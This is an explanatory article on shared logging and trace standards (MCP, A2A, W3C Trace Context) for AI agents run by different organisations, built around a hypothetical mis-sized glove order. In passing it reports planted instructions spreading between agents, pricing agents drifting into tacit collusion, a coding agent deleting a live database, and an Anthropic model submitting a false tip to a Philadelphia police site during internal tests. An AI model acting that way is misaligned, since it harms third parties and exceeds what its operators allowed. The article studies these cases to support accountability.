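# Common observability standards for AI agents that work across organisations

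## Agents, protocols and the records they leave

Observability standards for AI agents are shared formats for recording what an agent did, so that people who did not build it can work out what happened and why. Software teams have long used such formats within their own companies. When agents from different companies hand tasks to one another, each company records only its own part of the work, usually in a form that suits its own engineers. If an order or a payment goes wrong, the evidence is spread across several companies' files. Advocates of common standards argue that these agents can work together accountably only if the companies agree in advance how to write those files and how to match them up.

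### AI agents and the agentic web

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to define an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework they wrote for Australia's industry department. By their definition, a system without the loop is not an agent, however good its language model. Ordinary software around the model turns its output into an action, such as a database query, and returns the outcome to the model as new input. This software can also halt the loop until a person approves the next action. "Planning" here means output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.

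The loop makes records more important for agents than for conventional software. A developer can often find out what a conventional program did with an order by reading its code and running it again on the same input. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, and Reid and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of their instructions. A second run may therefore take a different course, so the developer has to rely on what was recorded during the first.

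The agentic web is the use of the open internet by agents with different owners to find, instruct and transact with one another. A draft paper from a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Community Group, an open discussion group hosted by the standards body, describes a web whose main actors are agents rather than people with browsers. A customer's personal agent would deal directly with a company's agent and might never load the company's website. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) prefer the name "Web of Agents" and distinguish it from "agentic AI", their term for the organisation and abilities of teams of agents. A company can run such a team entirely on its own machines, but agents that belong to strangers need open standards to work together.

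It is hard to say how much of this web exists. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues, an Australian team, consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. Agents that face the public mostly do narrow jobs, such as answering customers' queries from a handbook. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports more activity, with agents from different makers already exchanging work in supply chains, in financial services and on Huawei's phones. The Foundation hosts the protocol it describes and gives no traffic figures, while Reid's team spoke only to a selection of firms. Both are probably right, in that a few large platforms and supply chains have started connecting agents but most organisations have not.

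### Two protocols

A protocol is an agreed set of message formats and rules for exchanging messages. The two protocols that matter most here cover different kinds of exchange.

Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools and data sources. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. The owner of a tool, such as a stock database or an ordering system, runs an MCP server, and a client in the agent's application connects to it. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, a server can offer tools (functions that the model may run), resources (data) and prompts (message templates). To use a tool, the client sends a short structured request containing the tool's name and arguments (the values for that call). In July 2026 MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request is now independent and labelled with the protocol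 version and the client software's name and version, and any of the server's machines can handle it. This suits large services, but the protocol no longer supplies a session number to link calls, so developers who want to link them must pass their own identifier. The maintainers also began to retire MCP's built-in logging feature. A note in the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) directs developers instead to OpenTelemetry, the open-source project that maintains the most widely used vendor-neutral formats for such records.

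The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets one agent give a task to another. Google released it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, summarises it as four objects. An agent card is a public file that states what an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is the unit of work, with an ID and a state such as submitted, working, completed or failed. An artifact is whatever the task produces. The client does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, and the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this opacity among its guiding principles. Opacity allows rival firms to cooperate without opening their systems to each other, but it limits a client's record of the work on the other side to the messages exchanged, a list of states and a result.

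Many transactions need both protocols. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes a car repair shop whose mechanic agent runs a diagnostic scanner over MCP, then asks a parts supplier's agent over A2A whether a part is in stock. The scanner has fixed inputs and outputs, while the supplier's agent decides how to find the answer and may well call its own MCP tools.

### Telemetry and observability

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about its activity. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* divides it into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a message with a time attached, such as "order received, 13:26:23". Engineers also use "the log" loosely to mean all the telemetry a company keeps. A metric is a number that summarises activity over a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the last hour. A span is the record of one timed operation. It contains the operation's name,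 when it began and ended, whether it succeeded, and attributes, which are named fields such as the server's address. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one request.

When someone opens a web page, the request may pass through a gateway, a backend service and a database. Each produces a span, and the trace nests these spans so an engineer can see which step was slow or failed. Individual log messages seldom show this because they usually lack context, such as where a call came from. An agent's trace can have the same structure, with one span for the whole task and, nested inside it, a span for each call to the language model or a tool.

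Observability is how well someone can work out from a system's telemetry what the system did and why. OpenTelemetry considers a system observable if people can ask new questions about it without knowing its inner workings, including questions about problems nobody foresaw.

Monitoring is narrower than observability. An operator decides beforehand which problems to watch for, sets an alarm at a failure rate of, say, 1 percent, and gets no alert for a fault that no alarm covers. An auditor checks conduct against a rule, such as a requirement that a manager approve every order above the spending limit. Evaluation mostly happens before use, when developers try an agent on test tasks to see whether it is fit for the job, although Reid and colleagues want it to continue for as long as the agent runs. Monitoring and auditing can both succeed with records designed for one known purpose, but observability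 needs records detailed enough to answer questions that come up only after the event. Engineers who find a gap in their own company's records can add the missing telemetry for next time, but they can't do that in a supplier's system.

### What "observability protocol" can mean

The phrase "observability protocol" can refer to any of four agreements, and having one of them does not bring the others.

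A common observability standard may mean an agreement on identifiers. If every system that handles a request copies the same number into its records, someone can later pick out the records that belong together. The usual standard for this on the web is W3C Trace Context. A standard may also mean a shared vocabulary, which fixes the names and meanings of the fields inside a record, so that one developer does not write `http.request.method` where another writes `verb`. OpenTelemetry calls its agreed lists of such names semantic conventions.

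The phrase may also mean a transport, the format and channel that carry telemetry from the program that produced it to the place where people store and search it. OpenTelemetry has one called OTLP. Or the phrase may mean the rules on who may read what. Under the A2A Project's rule for tasks, a server must list only the tasks that the client has permission to see. Access rules matter even more for telemetry, since it can contain prices, customers' names and the full text of instructions.

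Developers choose these pieces separately. In a proposal for agent traffic on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, the Kube Agentic Networking group takes its field names from OpenTelemetry and its linking identifiers from W3C Trace Context. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* says that clients and servers "should" take part in tracing and pass the identifiers along. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation, which developers may set aside for a good reason. Even if two companies follow it exactly, their records may be linked but use different words for the same thing, or one company may decline to show its records.

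### An order that goes wrong

In a hypothetical example of these protocols working together, company A's purchasing agent needs 20 packs of disposable gloves. It sends the request over A2A to a sourcing agent at company B, whose business is finding suppliers. B's agent opens a task, compares several sellers and chooses company C, which has no agent but runs an MCP server with an ordering tool. B's agent calls the tool, and C's server confirms the order. B's agent then marks the task as completed and sends A a confirmation. A few days later, A receives 200 packs instead of 20.

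All three companies keep careful records by ordinary standards.

| Company | What its log holds | What lies outside its log |
|---|---|---|
| A | The request for 20 packs; the ID of the task at B; the states submitted, working and completed; B's confirmation | How B's agent did the work, and what passed between B and C |
| B | A's request; the steps of its own agent, as far as B records them; the call to C's ordering tool; C's reply | A's internal approvals, and what C's systems did after the call came in |
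| C | The tool call and its arguments; the name and version of B's client software; the order and the dispatch; a status of "OK" | A's request, and the reasons for the call |

Every system reports success, and every report is accurate. "Completed" in A's log means that B's agent finished the task without declaring a failure. "OK" in C's log means that the ordering tool ran without an error. Neither status shows whether the right amount of goods reached the customer. OpenTelemetry illustrates the same gap with a web shop that is up 100 percent of the time but does not always add the black shoes to the basket when a customer clicks on them. Monitoring failure rates would not have caught the problem with the glove order, because none of the three companies counts what happened as a failure. Evaluation might also have missed it if each company tested only its own system.

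A's staff can prove that they asked for 20 packs. C's staff can prove that an order came from B and that the goods went out. B's staff hold both the request and the call, but they cannot see how C's systems handled the call. Working only from their own log, nobody at any of the three companies can establish:

- which entry in C's log belongs to A's request, if B sends C hundreds of orders a day and the ID of A's task appears in none of them;
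- at which step the quantity went wrong;
- whether B's agent acted reasonably on what it knew at the time;
- whether anyone at A had given B's agent the authority to buy from C, and up to what amount.

A fifth question, who should pay for the 180 surplus packs, depends on the answers to the others. Reid and colleagues use "attribution" to mean assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to agents and to the people or organisations they act for. In their account, attribution is a matter of keeping records when only one agent is involved. With several agents, someone may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards, and some failures have no single faulty step.

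## Why agents from different developers need a common record format

The glove order went through without a common record format, and the lack of one mattered only when someone asked what had gone wrong. So whether common records are a "precondition" for agents working together depends on whether working together includes being able to investigate failures.

"Need" can mean three things here. The first is that agents cannot exchange messages without common records. The second is that people need these records so that somebody can explain the outcome, correct it and bear the cost. The third and broadest is that large numbers of agents cannot operate safely without them. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

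### Exchanging messages

Agents probably don't need shared records to exchange messages. Agents that use A2A cooperate without seeing each other's inner workings, a principle that the specification calls "opaque execution". *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have built it into their cloud platforms. "Support" is a loose term and the count does not measure traffic, but companies are unlikely to adopt a protocol that cannot deliver messages.

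An experiment provides more direct evidence. Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, modified the code of A2A and two other agent protocols, ACP and Agora, so that agents built for one could find and work with agents built for another. This took about 200 lines of code per protocol. The overhead of a request rose from 9.17 to 10.4 milliseconds for an A2A agent and from 93.04 to 96.02 milliseconds for an ACP agent, which is a small increase compared with the 3.3 seconds the language model needed on average to write its answer. Their design has four parts, which cover messaging, a document explaining how to interact with each agent, memory of the conversation, and a way to discover agents. It has no part for logs or traces. Sharma and colleagues call the four parts sufficient for collaboration, and their working code supports this as far as completing a task is concerned.

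Dey and Viradecha audited Agentverse, a commercial platform that had over 36,000 registered agents in early 2026. It offers a directory, a mailbox that holds messages for offline agents, and a way for agents to pay each other, but its logging is much more basic. Developers can fetch an agent's latest log entries but cannot search them, and the platform keeps only recent entries. Dey and Viradecha list observability among the missing capabilities, though agents still do business without it.

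Agents can therefore exchange messages without a common record format. Doing so also gives A and B a small common record, consisting of the task ID and states they share, but this record does not extend to C because B reached C through a different protocol.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument that people need common records, even if agents do not, grew out of *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024), which predates both MCP and A2A. The paper argues that society can't govern agents without information about where, why and how they are used, and by whom. It calls this information "visibility" and examines three ways to get it.

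An agent identifier shows that an AI agent took an action, and may also show which agent it was. When an agent calls another company's service, the identifier could be a header, a line of information sent with the request. Developers could add further details, such as the agent's permissions, its security tests and the person it acts for, and a service could reject requests without these details.

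In real-time monitoring, the company running the agent, or the owner of a tool it uses, checks the agent's activity as it happens and steps in if necessary. This does not require anyone to store a record, but it catches only problems that a person, or more likely a program, can recognise immediately.

An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs and outputs, which investigators can use to reconstruct events. Chan and colleagues proposed that both the company running the agent and the owner of any tool the agent uses keep one. The company sees everything that goes into and comes out of its agent, while the tool's owner sees only the requests to that tool but knows more about their effects. They also suggested combining the logs of several agents, for example to model how a malfunction might spread between them. They offered these as options for further study and did not call for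 immediate adoption, partly because a detailed record of someone's agent may amount to a record of that person's life.

It takes four more claims to get from there to a common format:

1. Some failures arise between agents, where no single organisation can see them.
2. To find these failures, someone has to join the records of several organisations.
3. Joining the records requires a common format.
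4. When strangers' agents meet in the open, neither contracts between pairs of companies nor the rules of a single platform can supply that format.

### Failures that no single organisation sees

The fullest treatment of failures between agents is a framework that Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote for Australia's AI Safety Institute. They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a platform. In an open environment, no central body sets rules, and an agent may have no information about the agent it is dealing with. The table adds who could insist on a record format in each tier, which follows from who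 sets the rules.

| Tier | Example | Basis for trust | Who could insist on a record format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A company's own help-desk agents | The company knows where each agent came from | The company |
| Federated governance | Sellers' pricing agents in one marketplace | An agreement or a platform stands between the parties | The parties together, or the platform |
| Open environment | A personal agent dealing with an unknown seller's agent | Each side verifies the other, or there is no trust | Nobody |

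A single transaction can involve more than one tier. For example, A and B may have a standing agreement about purchases, while A and C have never dealt with each other.

Reid and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case of price collusion. Several large businesses sell the same kinds of goods in an online marketplace whose terms forbid collusion. Each business tells its pricing agent to maximise the business's own profit margin. The agents track competitors' prices and how demand responds. Over many adjustments, each agent's data show that competitors match a price cut, which costs all the sellers money, and often follow a price rise. Prices settle well above the competitive level, although the agents have exchanged no messages and none of the businesses asked for this result. A seller that reads its own agent's log will find a series of sensible pricing decisions.

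An organisation can see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern that those agents form with other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap.

The marketplace is invented, but something similar has happened with older software. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36 percent after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing. Those algorithms were not language models and had no channel for communicating. Researchers have since seen language-model agents reach inflated prices too, though only in simulations.

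Planted instructions can also spread from company to company without anyone seeing the whole path. An attacker hides text in a web page or message that tells any agent reading it to do something harmful and pass the text on. Each organisation notices, at most, a small oddity such as an unexpected call to an outside service. Researchers documented 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This figure does not measure how many agents obeyed.

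A sceptic can argue that these problems are marginal for now, because few companies connect their agents to anyone else's and the best-known accidents involve one agent inside one organisation, such as a coding agent that deleted a live database. Reid and colleagues cannot refute this, because they offer an analytical framework and did not estimate how often failures occur. They reason from the conditions of a deployment to the failures it could produce, using simulations, older technology and invented cases as illustrations, and they cover the failures they considered most important. They also report that data on agent failures are scarce, since companies worry about their reputations and outsiders mostly hear about the dramatic cases.

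The framework still supports the claim that some failures go unnoticed by every individual organisation, because that claim needs only a credible mechanism and a few precedents, and the petrol stations are a good precedent. A company cannot work out from this how much to spend on better records. Advocates also cannot treat the lack of reported cases as a sign of a large hidden problem, even though failures that nobody can see would be missing from the statistics.

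### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident in July 2026 left two organisations with unconnected records of the same event. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, on a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips. On 18 July the model filled in and submitted the page's tip form. The tip said that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Its instructions ruled out logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

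Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police had known nothing about it and called the delay "unacceptable". They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never sent to investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incident with cases that had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair as far as the tip is concerned.

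For 81 days, nobody connected the two records of this event. The website had an anonymous message that seemed to come from a member of the public, and Anthropic had a transcript of the model's activity. The transcript was the only evidence of why the model acted as it did. Anthropic interprets it as showing that Claude was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

We can only infer what a shared identifier would have changed. If the model's request had carried an agent identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues describe, and the website had stored it with the tip, anyone who opened the tip could have seen that software had sent it and which company to contact. The website could also have rejected the tip automatically. If Anthropic's transcript had contained the same identifier, the company could have confirmed the match within minutes of a call from the police.

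However, an identifier would not have stopped the model from submitting the form, since nothing in its instructions forbade that. It also would not have given the police a reason to look through messages marked as spam, or shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery and its call to the police, a delay that had nothing to do with record formats.

The incident is also weaker support for common formats than it first appears. It involved one agent and an ordinary web form, and the two organisations eventually matched their records just by talking to each other. This worked because Anthropic already knew which website to name and what the model had written. C's staff receive hundreds of orders a day from B and have no such details to start from when A complains about its gloves.

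### Joining the records

Reid and colleagues use "broken attribution chain" for cases like the glove order, where agents from different organisations interact and nobody can combine the records needed to reconstruct what happened. They propose a single audit record made up of a segment from each participant, with a shared way of identifying agents and each participant's signature on its own segment.

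Joining records can serve two purposes, which require different data. To reconstruct one transaction, an investigator has to line up A's request, the steps of B's agent and C's order, which requires an identifier that appears in all three logs. To detect a pattern like parallel price rises, a monitor has to collect the same few facts, such as product, price and time, from many sellers, and can ignore how individual requests connect.

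In the price-collusion case, the marketplace already holds every seller's prices in a single format. It could spot matching price rises without looking at any agent's log, and Reid and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring as a backstop. But prices alone may not be enough to tell collusion from an ordinary response to higher wholesale costs, so an investigator would also want the recorded reasoning of several sellers' agents, which the sellers hold.

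A commercial lawyer might object that nobody needs to know the cause. B's agent confirmed an order for 20 packs, so A can return the other 180 at B's expense. If B thinks C made the mistake, B can pursue C. Companies have traded this way for centuries without reading their suppliers' internal records. For an order of gloves the lawyer is probably right, because A already has the messages that show what it ordered, and an investigation would cost more than the goods.

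This works less well once the stakes rise or the chain of contracts breaks. B and C still have to settle the matter between themselves, and each may sincerely claim that its own agent acted correctly. Compensation also doesn't prevent the same error on later orders. Customers who overpaid because of tacit collusion may not know they have a complaint. Joined records therefore matter most when "answering for the outcome" includes explaining and correcting it. The contract and the messages are often enough for people who care only about who pays.

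Even a complete set of joined records may not identify a culprit. If investigators traced every decision in the price-collusion example, they might find that each agent responded reasonably to the others. They would then know how the prices rose but still need a rule for deciding which sellers, if any, are responsible.

### Translators and common formats

Suppose 12 companies keep logs in 12 different formats, and any of them may need to read any other's. Converting each format directly into the 11 others takes 12 × 11 = 132 one-way translators. If the companies agree on a common format, each needs only one translator into it and one out of it, for a total of 2 × 12 = 24.

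If *n* companies each use their own format, they need *n*(*n* − 1) translators to convert directly between every pair, but only 2*n* to convert through a common format. Adding a thirteenth company would require 24 more translators with direct conversion and 2 more with a common format. For 50 companies, the totals are 2,450 and 100.

The advantage disappears in small groups. For three companies both formulas give 6, so A, B and C would save nothing if they were the only firms involved. An investigator who only wants to read 12 companies' logs in one place needs 12 translators, fewer than the formulas give, because nothing has to be converted back.

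These numbers don't measure how much trouble each translator causes. Sharma and colleagues give three reasons to distrust translation between agents' message protocols. Translators break as the protocols on either side change. They give attackers something new to exploit, as happened with the software bridges between blockchains. And they become harder to maintain as the number of protocols grows. The first problem could be worse for logs than for messages. If a company renames a field, the 11 translators that read its logs may silently drop that field, and perhaps nobody will notice until there is a dispute.

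Language models put this calculation in doubt. Sharma and colleagues themselves let agents describe their interfaces in any form, including plain prose, reasoning that a language model can interpret it. An agent can ask the other agent about anything unclear. If models can interpret any interface description, they can presumably interpret any log. A model could write all 132 translators and rewrite them whenever a format changes.

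Much of this objection is correct. When two logs contain the same fact under different names, such as `verb` and `http.request.method`, a model can match them. For a large file, it can write a conversion program once and run that on every entry. This is much faster than having the model translate entries one at a time, which would take about 38 days for a million entries at 3.3 seconds each, the average time for an answer in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues. The labour of translation is therefore no longer a strong reason for a common format.

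However, a model can translate only what the logs contain, and C's log doesn't contain A's task ID. A model could look for an order of the right size at about the right time, but the size was wrong, so a search of C's log for orders of 20 packs would miss the order for 200.

Log entries can also be ambiguous. A bare "20" could mean packs, boxes or single gloves. During a live exchange, an agent can ask the other side which it means, but an investigator months later has to ask C's staff, who may not remember and may have a financial interest in the answer. Two models might also translate the same entry differently, and B and C would then have a second dispute, about the translation. If a published format had defined the field before the order, both sides would have to start from the same reading.

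To join their records, companies have to agree beforehand on whatever nobody can recover later, which means the identifiers that link the records and the meaning of the fields most likely to matter in a dispute. They don't need a common format for everything else, because they can keep it in private formats and translate it if needed.

### How much to fix in advance

This narrower version is close to the position of Sharma and colleagues, who want agent developers to adopt minimal standards, taken from existing web technology where possible. They point to the OSI model, an ambitious attempt by international standards bodies to specify how computers of every make should communicate. It lost out to TCP/IP, a more pragmatic set of protocols on which the internet still runs. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a single imposed protocol tends to stifle innovation and often fails to win users.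 They prefer the example of HTTP and HTML, which started small and grew as people found new uses for the web.

A standard that prescribed every field of an agent's log today would soon be out of date. The removal of sessions from MCP, for instance, would have broken any record format that relied on session numbers to link tool calls. A format that linked them with an identifier independent of any particular protocol would have kept working.

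However, TCP/IP's modest scope was only one of its advantages. It also had working software and American government funding early on, so this one comparison cannot prove that small standards win. OSI is better read as a warning that a thorough specification can fail despite official backing.

Some developers would prefer to wait for the best approach to emerge through competition. Sharma and colleagues respond that competition among messaging apps produced a few popular services, but users of one still could not message users of another. They concede that early standards slow progress, and say this is why they want only minimal ones.

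Another reason not to wait for a common record format is that companies feel much less pressure to make their records compatible than their messages. If two companies' message formats don't match, the order fails at once and somebody fixes the problem, but a mismatch in their log formats has no effect until there is a dispute, when it is too late to add the missing fields. This may be why Sharma and colleagues' blueprint leaves observability out.

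Advocates of common records have to be careful about what they include, because a standard doesn't stay minimal if everyone adds one more useful thing. An identifier that each system copies into its log and passes on is a very small addition, but a full vocabulary for everything an agent might do is much larger, and advocates would have to justify it separately.

### Contracts, platforms and open encounters

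Companies that want matching records could write the format into their contracts. If 12 companies all trade with one another, they need 66 such agreements, one for each pair, which is tedious but feasible. The greater difficulty is that company A's contract with company B does not bind company C. B can require the same format in its own contract with C, as manufacturers already do with quality standards, and this would probably work in a stable supply chain.

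A platform can do the same job with less paperwork. Reid and colleagues describe how a marketplace could require its participants to use common message formats and share monitoring data. Payment networks already do something similar. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a cardholder authorise an agent to make purchases. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the bank that issued the card can each recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made the transaction.

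If a few marketplaces, cloud providers and payment networks end up carrying most of the trade between agents, their rules might be enough. The current market offers some support for this view, since most public-facing agents do narrow jobs that fit well within a platform's rules.

But a platform's rules apply only on that platform. A payment network can show that an agent paid for 200 packs, but not how 20 became 200 before the payment. Dey and Viradecha describe the big cloud providers' identity systems for agents as proprietary and their directories as siloed. A buyer's agent on one cloud and a seller's agent on another would therefore face the original problem again, this time between platforms instead of companies. A platform's own records may also be poor, as the limited logs on Agentverse show.

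In an open environment, agents that have never interacted have no contract with each other, and no authority has the right to impose a format on them. Only a public format, which any developer can adopt without permission, could cover both agents.

Not everyone will use a system just because it is available to them. Dishonest operators have good reason to stay out, and honest ones may see little benefit until others have joined. Reid and colleagues point to website encryption as an encouraging precedent. It became nearly universal after an organisation called Let's Encrypt began issuing the necessary certificates automatically and for free. No comparable body yet issues identities for agents.

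A company whose agent deals with outside agents can still protect itself without anyone else's records. It can restrict its agent's tools, cap its spending, treat every unknown agent as hostile and have a person approve large commitments. These measures limit the company's own losses, and they are the strongest argument against the idea that safety depends on common records.

They do much less about harm that arises from many agents at once. Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as retail energy, in which many consumers' agents all switch to one seller after a small price cut. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents all move to the next seller, where the same thing happens. Each agent may be within its spending cap. Someone would need comparable data from many agents and sellers to see the cycle coming.

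Even with such data, people may not be able to act in time. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices swing too fast because each exchange sees every trade on its own market and has the power to stop it. Reid and colleagues say that methods for monitoring whole populations of agents in open environments are at an early stage, and that no institution exists to run them. The claim that large-scale safety depends on common records is therefore plausible but untested. A monitor would need comparable data, but nobody has built one that shows the data would be enough.

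## How trace identifiers link records held by different organisations

A, B and C could link their records of the glove order with W3C Trace Context, which developers of agent protocols have adopted instead of inventing their own standard. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) explains that the web needed a standard because makers of tracing software passed identifiers along in incompatible ways. This caused little trouble while a single product monitored a whole system, but the trace broke when a request crossed into a system that used a different product.

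### Trace Context, field by field

The core of the standard is a short line of text, `traceparent`, which a system attaches to each request it sends. This is one of the W3C's examples:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

Hyphens separate four fields, all in hexadecimal (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f).

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
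| Trace ID | `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736` | The whole chain of work that one request sets off |
| Parent ID | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The caller's span, from which this request came |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded its part (`00` if it did not) |

The system that starts the chain picks the trace ID, preferably at random. The ID's 32 hexadecimal digits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, so companies can pick IDs without contacting each other or a central registry and still expect no duplicates.

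A system that receives a `traceparent` keeps the trace ID and gives its own span a new ID. When it calls another system, it puts its span's ID in the parent field. If it receives no `traceparent`, or an invalid one, it starts a new trace with a new ID and doesn't report an error, so a broken link can go unnoticed for a long time.

Two optional headers can travel with `traceparent`. The first, `tracestate`, carries data in each tracing product's own format. It holds up to 32 entries, with the newest on the left. In the W3C's example, a request goes from a system that uses the tracing product Congo to one that uses Rojo, then to another that uses Congo. Rojo adds its own entry and leaves Congo's in place, so the second Congo system can still read the position that the first one recorded. Someone only matching A's records with C's can usually ignore `tracestate`.

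The other header, `baggage`, carries facts that the companies choose. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) defines it as a separate standard that works with or without tracing. A could put its purchase order number there, and C could store the number with the order. Systems have to pass on every entry if there are no more than 64 entries and they total no more than 8,192 bytes. Above either limit, systems may drop some. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* uses `baggage` for the IDs of the agent and of the user who authorised it, because gateways need these to decide whether to allow a call. Every company that receives the header can read its contents, so A has to be careful about what it includes.

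### The glove order as one trace

Suppose A's purchasing software had started a trace with the W3C's sample trace ID, and B and C had both followed the standard. Together, the three companies would hold seven spans. Real span IDs are 16 random digits, but the table shortens them to two characters, starting with the company's letter.

| Recorded by | Operation | Span ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
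| A | Buy 20 packs of gloves | `a1` | none |
| A | Send the task to B | `a2` | `a1` |
| B | Carry out A's task | `b1` | `a2` |
| B | Compare sellers | `b2` | `b1` |
| B | Call C's ordering tool | `b3` | `b1` |
| C | Handle the tool call | `c1` | `b3` |
| C | Create the order | `c2` | `c1` |

A's request reaches B with `a2` in the parent field, so B's first span has `a2` as its parent. B's agent compares some sellers and calls C's tool with `b3` in the parent field. C receives the trace ID that A chose, but none of A's span IDs.

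C's staff could now search their log for that trace ID and find A's order among the hundreds that B sends each day. This resolves the first of the questions that no company could answer alone. The parent IDs also show the order of the steps, even if the three companies' clocks differ by a few seconds.

Anyone holding all seven spans could look for the step where the quantity changed. If `b1` contains 20 and `b3` contains 200, the error arose at B. If `b3` contains 20, the error may have arisen at C, or B and C may have disagreed about what they were counting. This works only if the companies recorded the quantity in their spans. Trace Context doesn't require them to record anything in particular.

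### How the identifier travels between agents

The A2A Project recommends sending trace context in ordinary HTTP headers. *Tracing Remote Agents* describes how AG2, a framework for building agents, does this. The AG2 client adds a `traceparent` header to every request to a remote agent. The AG2 server reads the header before the agent starts work, so every span it then produces is a descendant of the client's span.

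Vendors put the trace identifier in different places. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, puts it in the A2A message's metadata. Aion, another vendor, prefers headers but allows metadata when a connection cannot set headers. In the metadata, it stores the values under the web address of its own extension. A server that reads only headers will miss an identifier that the client put only in the metadata.

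MCP couldn't rely on HTTP headers because a client often runs a server as a program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, which has no such headers. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also lets clients mix unrelated requests on one connection, so an identifier for the connection would not identify a particular call. According to DEV Community, one MCP operation can also span several HTTP requests if the client has to retry.

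MCP's developers therefore put the identifier inside the message. Each request has a `_meta` field for information about the request itself, and the specification of 28 July 2026 reserves the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in that field. Clients may omit these keys, but their values must follow the W3C formats. The MCP changelog lists this as a minor change, since some software, including MCP's C# toolkit, already worked this way.

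The Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) naming rules call for a prefix, such as `com.example/`, on keys in `_meta`, so that two developers don't use the same name for different things. SEP-414, the proposal that settled the names of the three trace keys, exempts them from this rule. Without the exemption, some developers might have followed the rule and written `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. If B's software wrote the identifier under that name and C's looked for `traceparent`, C would find nothing and start a new trace. The order would still go through, but nothing would connect the two companies' records of it.

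The Agent Client Protocol, through which applications such as code editors talk to agents, reserves the same three keys. Cole (2025) proposed the change to prevent a similar accident, in which one side writes `_meta.traceparent` and the other looks for `_meta.otel.traceparent`. Using the same names in both protocols also lets developers reuse their tracing code. (IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, also abbreviated ACP, is a different protocol.)

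A gateway between the two ends may still lose the trace if it checks for the identifier in only one place. Kube Agentic Networking's worked example sends `traceparent` to an MCP gateway in an HTTP header, while a client that follows only the MCP specification would put it in `_meta`. The developer punitmahes, who wanted to trace agents through the Kong gateway, ran into this problem and asked for a feature that reads the identifier from `_meta`.

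### Passing an identifier forward or a record back

When organisation A calls organisation B, it sends B a `traceparent`. A learns nothing from this identifier about what B did, and can only use it later to ask B about a particular request. Alternatively, B can return an account of its work along with the result.

*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional addition to A2A that does this. The agent returns a `ResponseTrace`, a list of steps, each of which is a call to a tool or another agent. If an agent it calls also supports the extension, that agent's list can go inside the first agent's, and so on down the chain. For the glove order, A would have received a list that included B's call to C's ordering tool. The list would have stopped there, because C has no agent to return one.

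If B returns a record, A has it on file before any dispute starts and would not have to ask B for it later. But B writes the record and could leave out a step that makes B look bad. The record could also reveal B's suppliers, which a sourcing company may regard as its main asset. If B's agent crashes halfway through, A may get no record, just when it would be most useful.

Developers disagree about whether A2A agents should return trace data to their callers. The documentation of trpc-agent-go, a framework for building agents, treats an agent's internal steps as outside the protocol because A2A agents are supposed to be black boxes to each other. The framework still provides a way to return those steps for users who want to debug or audit a remote agent. Aion's extension has servers match records in shared storage instead of returning trace data. This is simple for one company with many agents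 but much harder for separate companies that share no storage.

The two methods work well together. If each step in B's list included the matching span ID, A could ask B to explain a specific span. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) also includes plans for a way to carry trace context in responses, though this would return identifiers, not an account of the work.

### Rejoining separate traces

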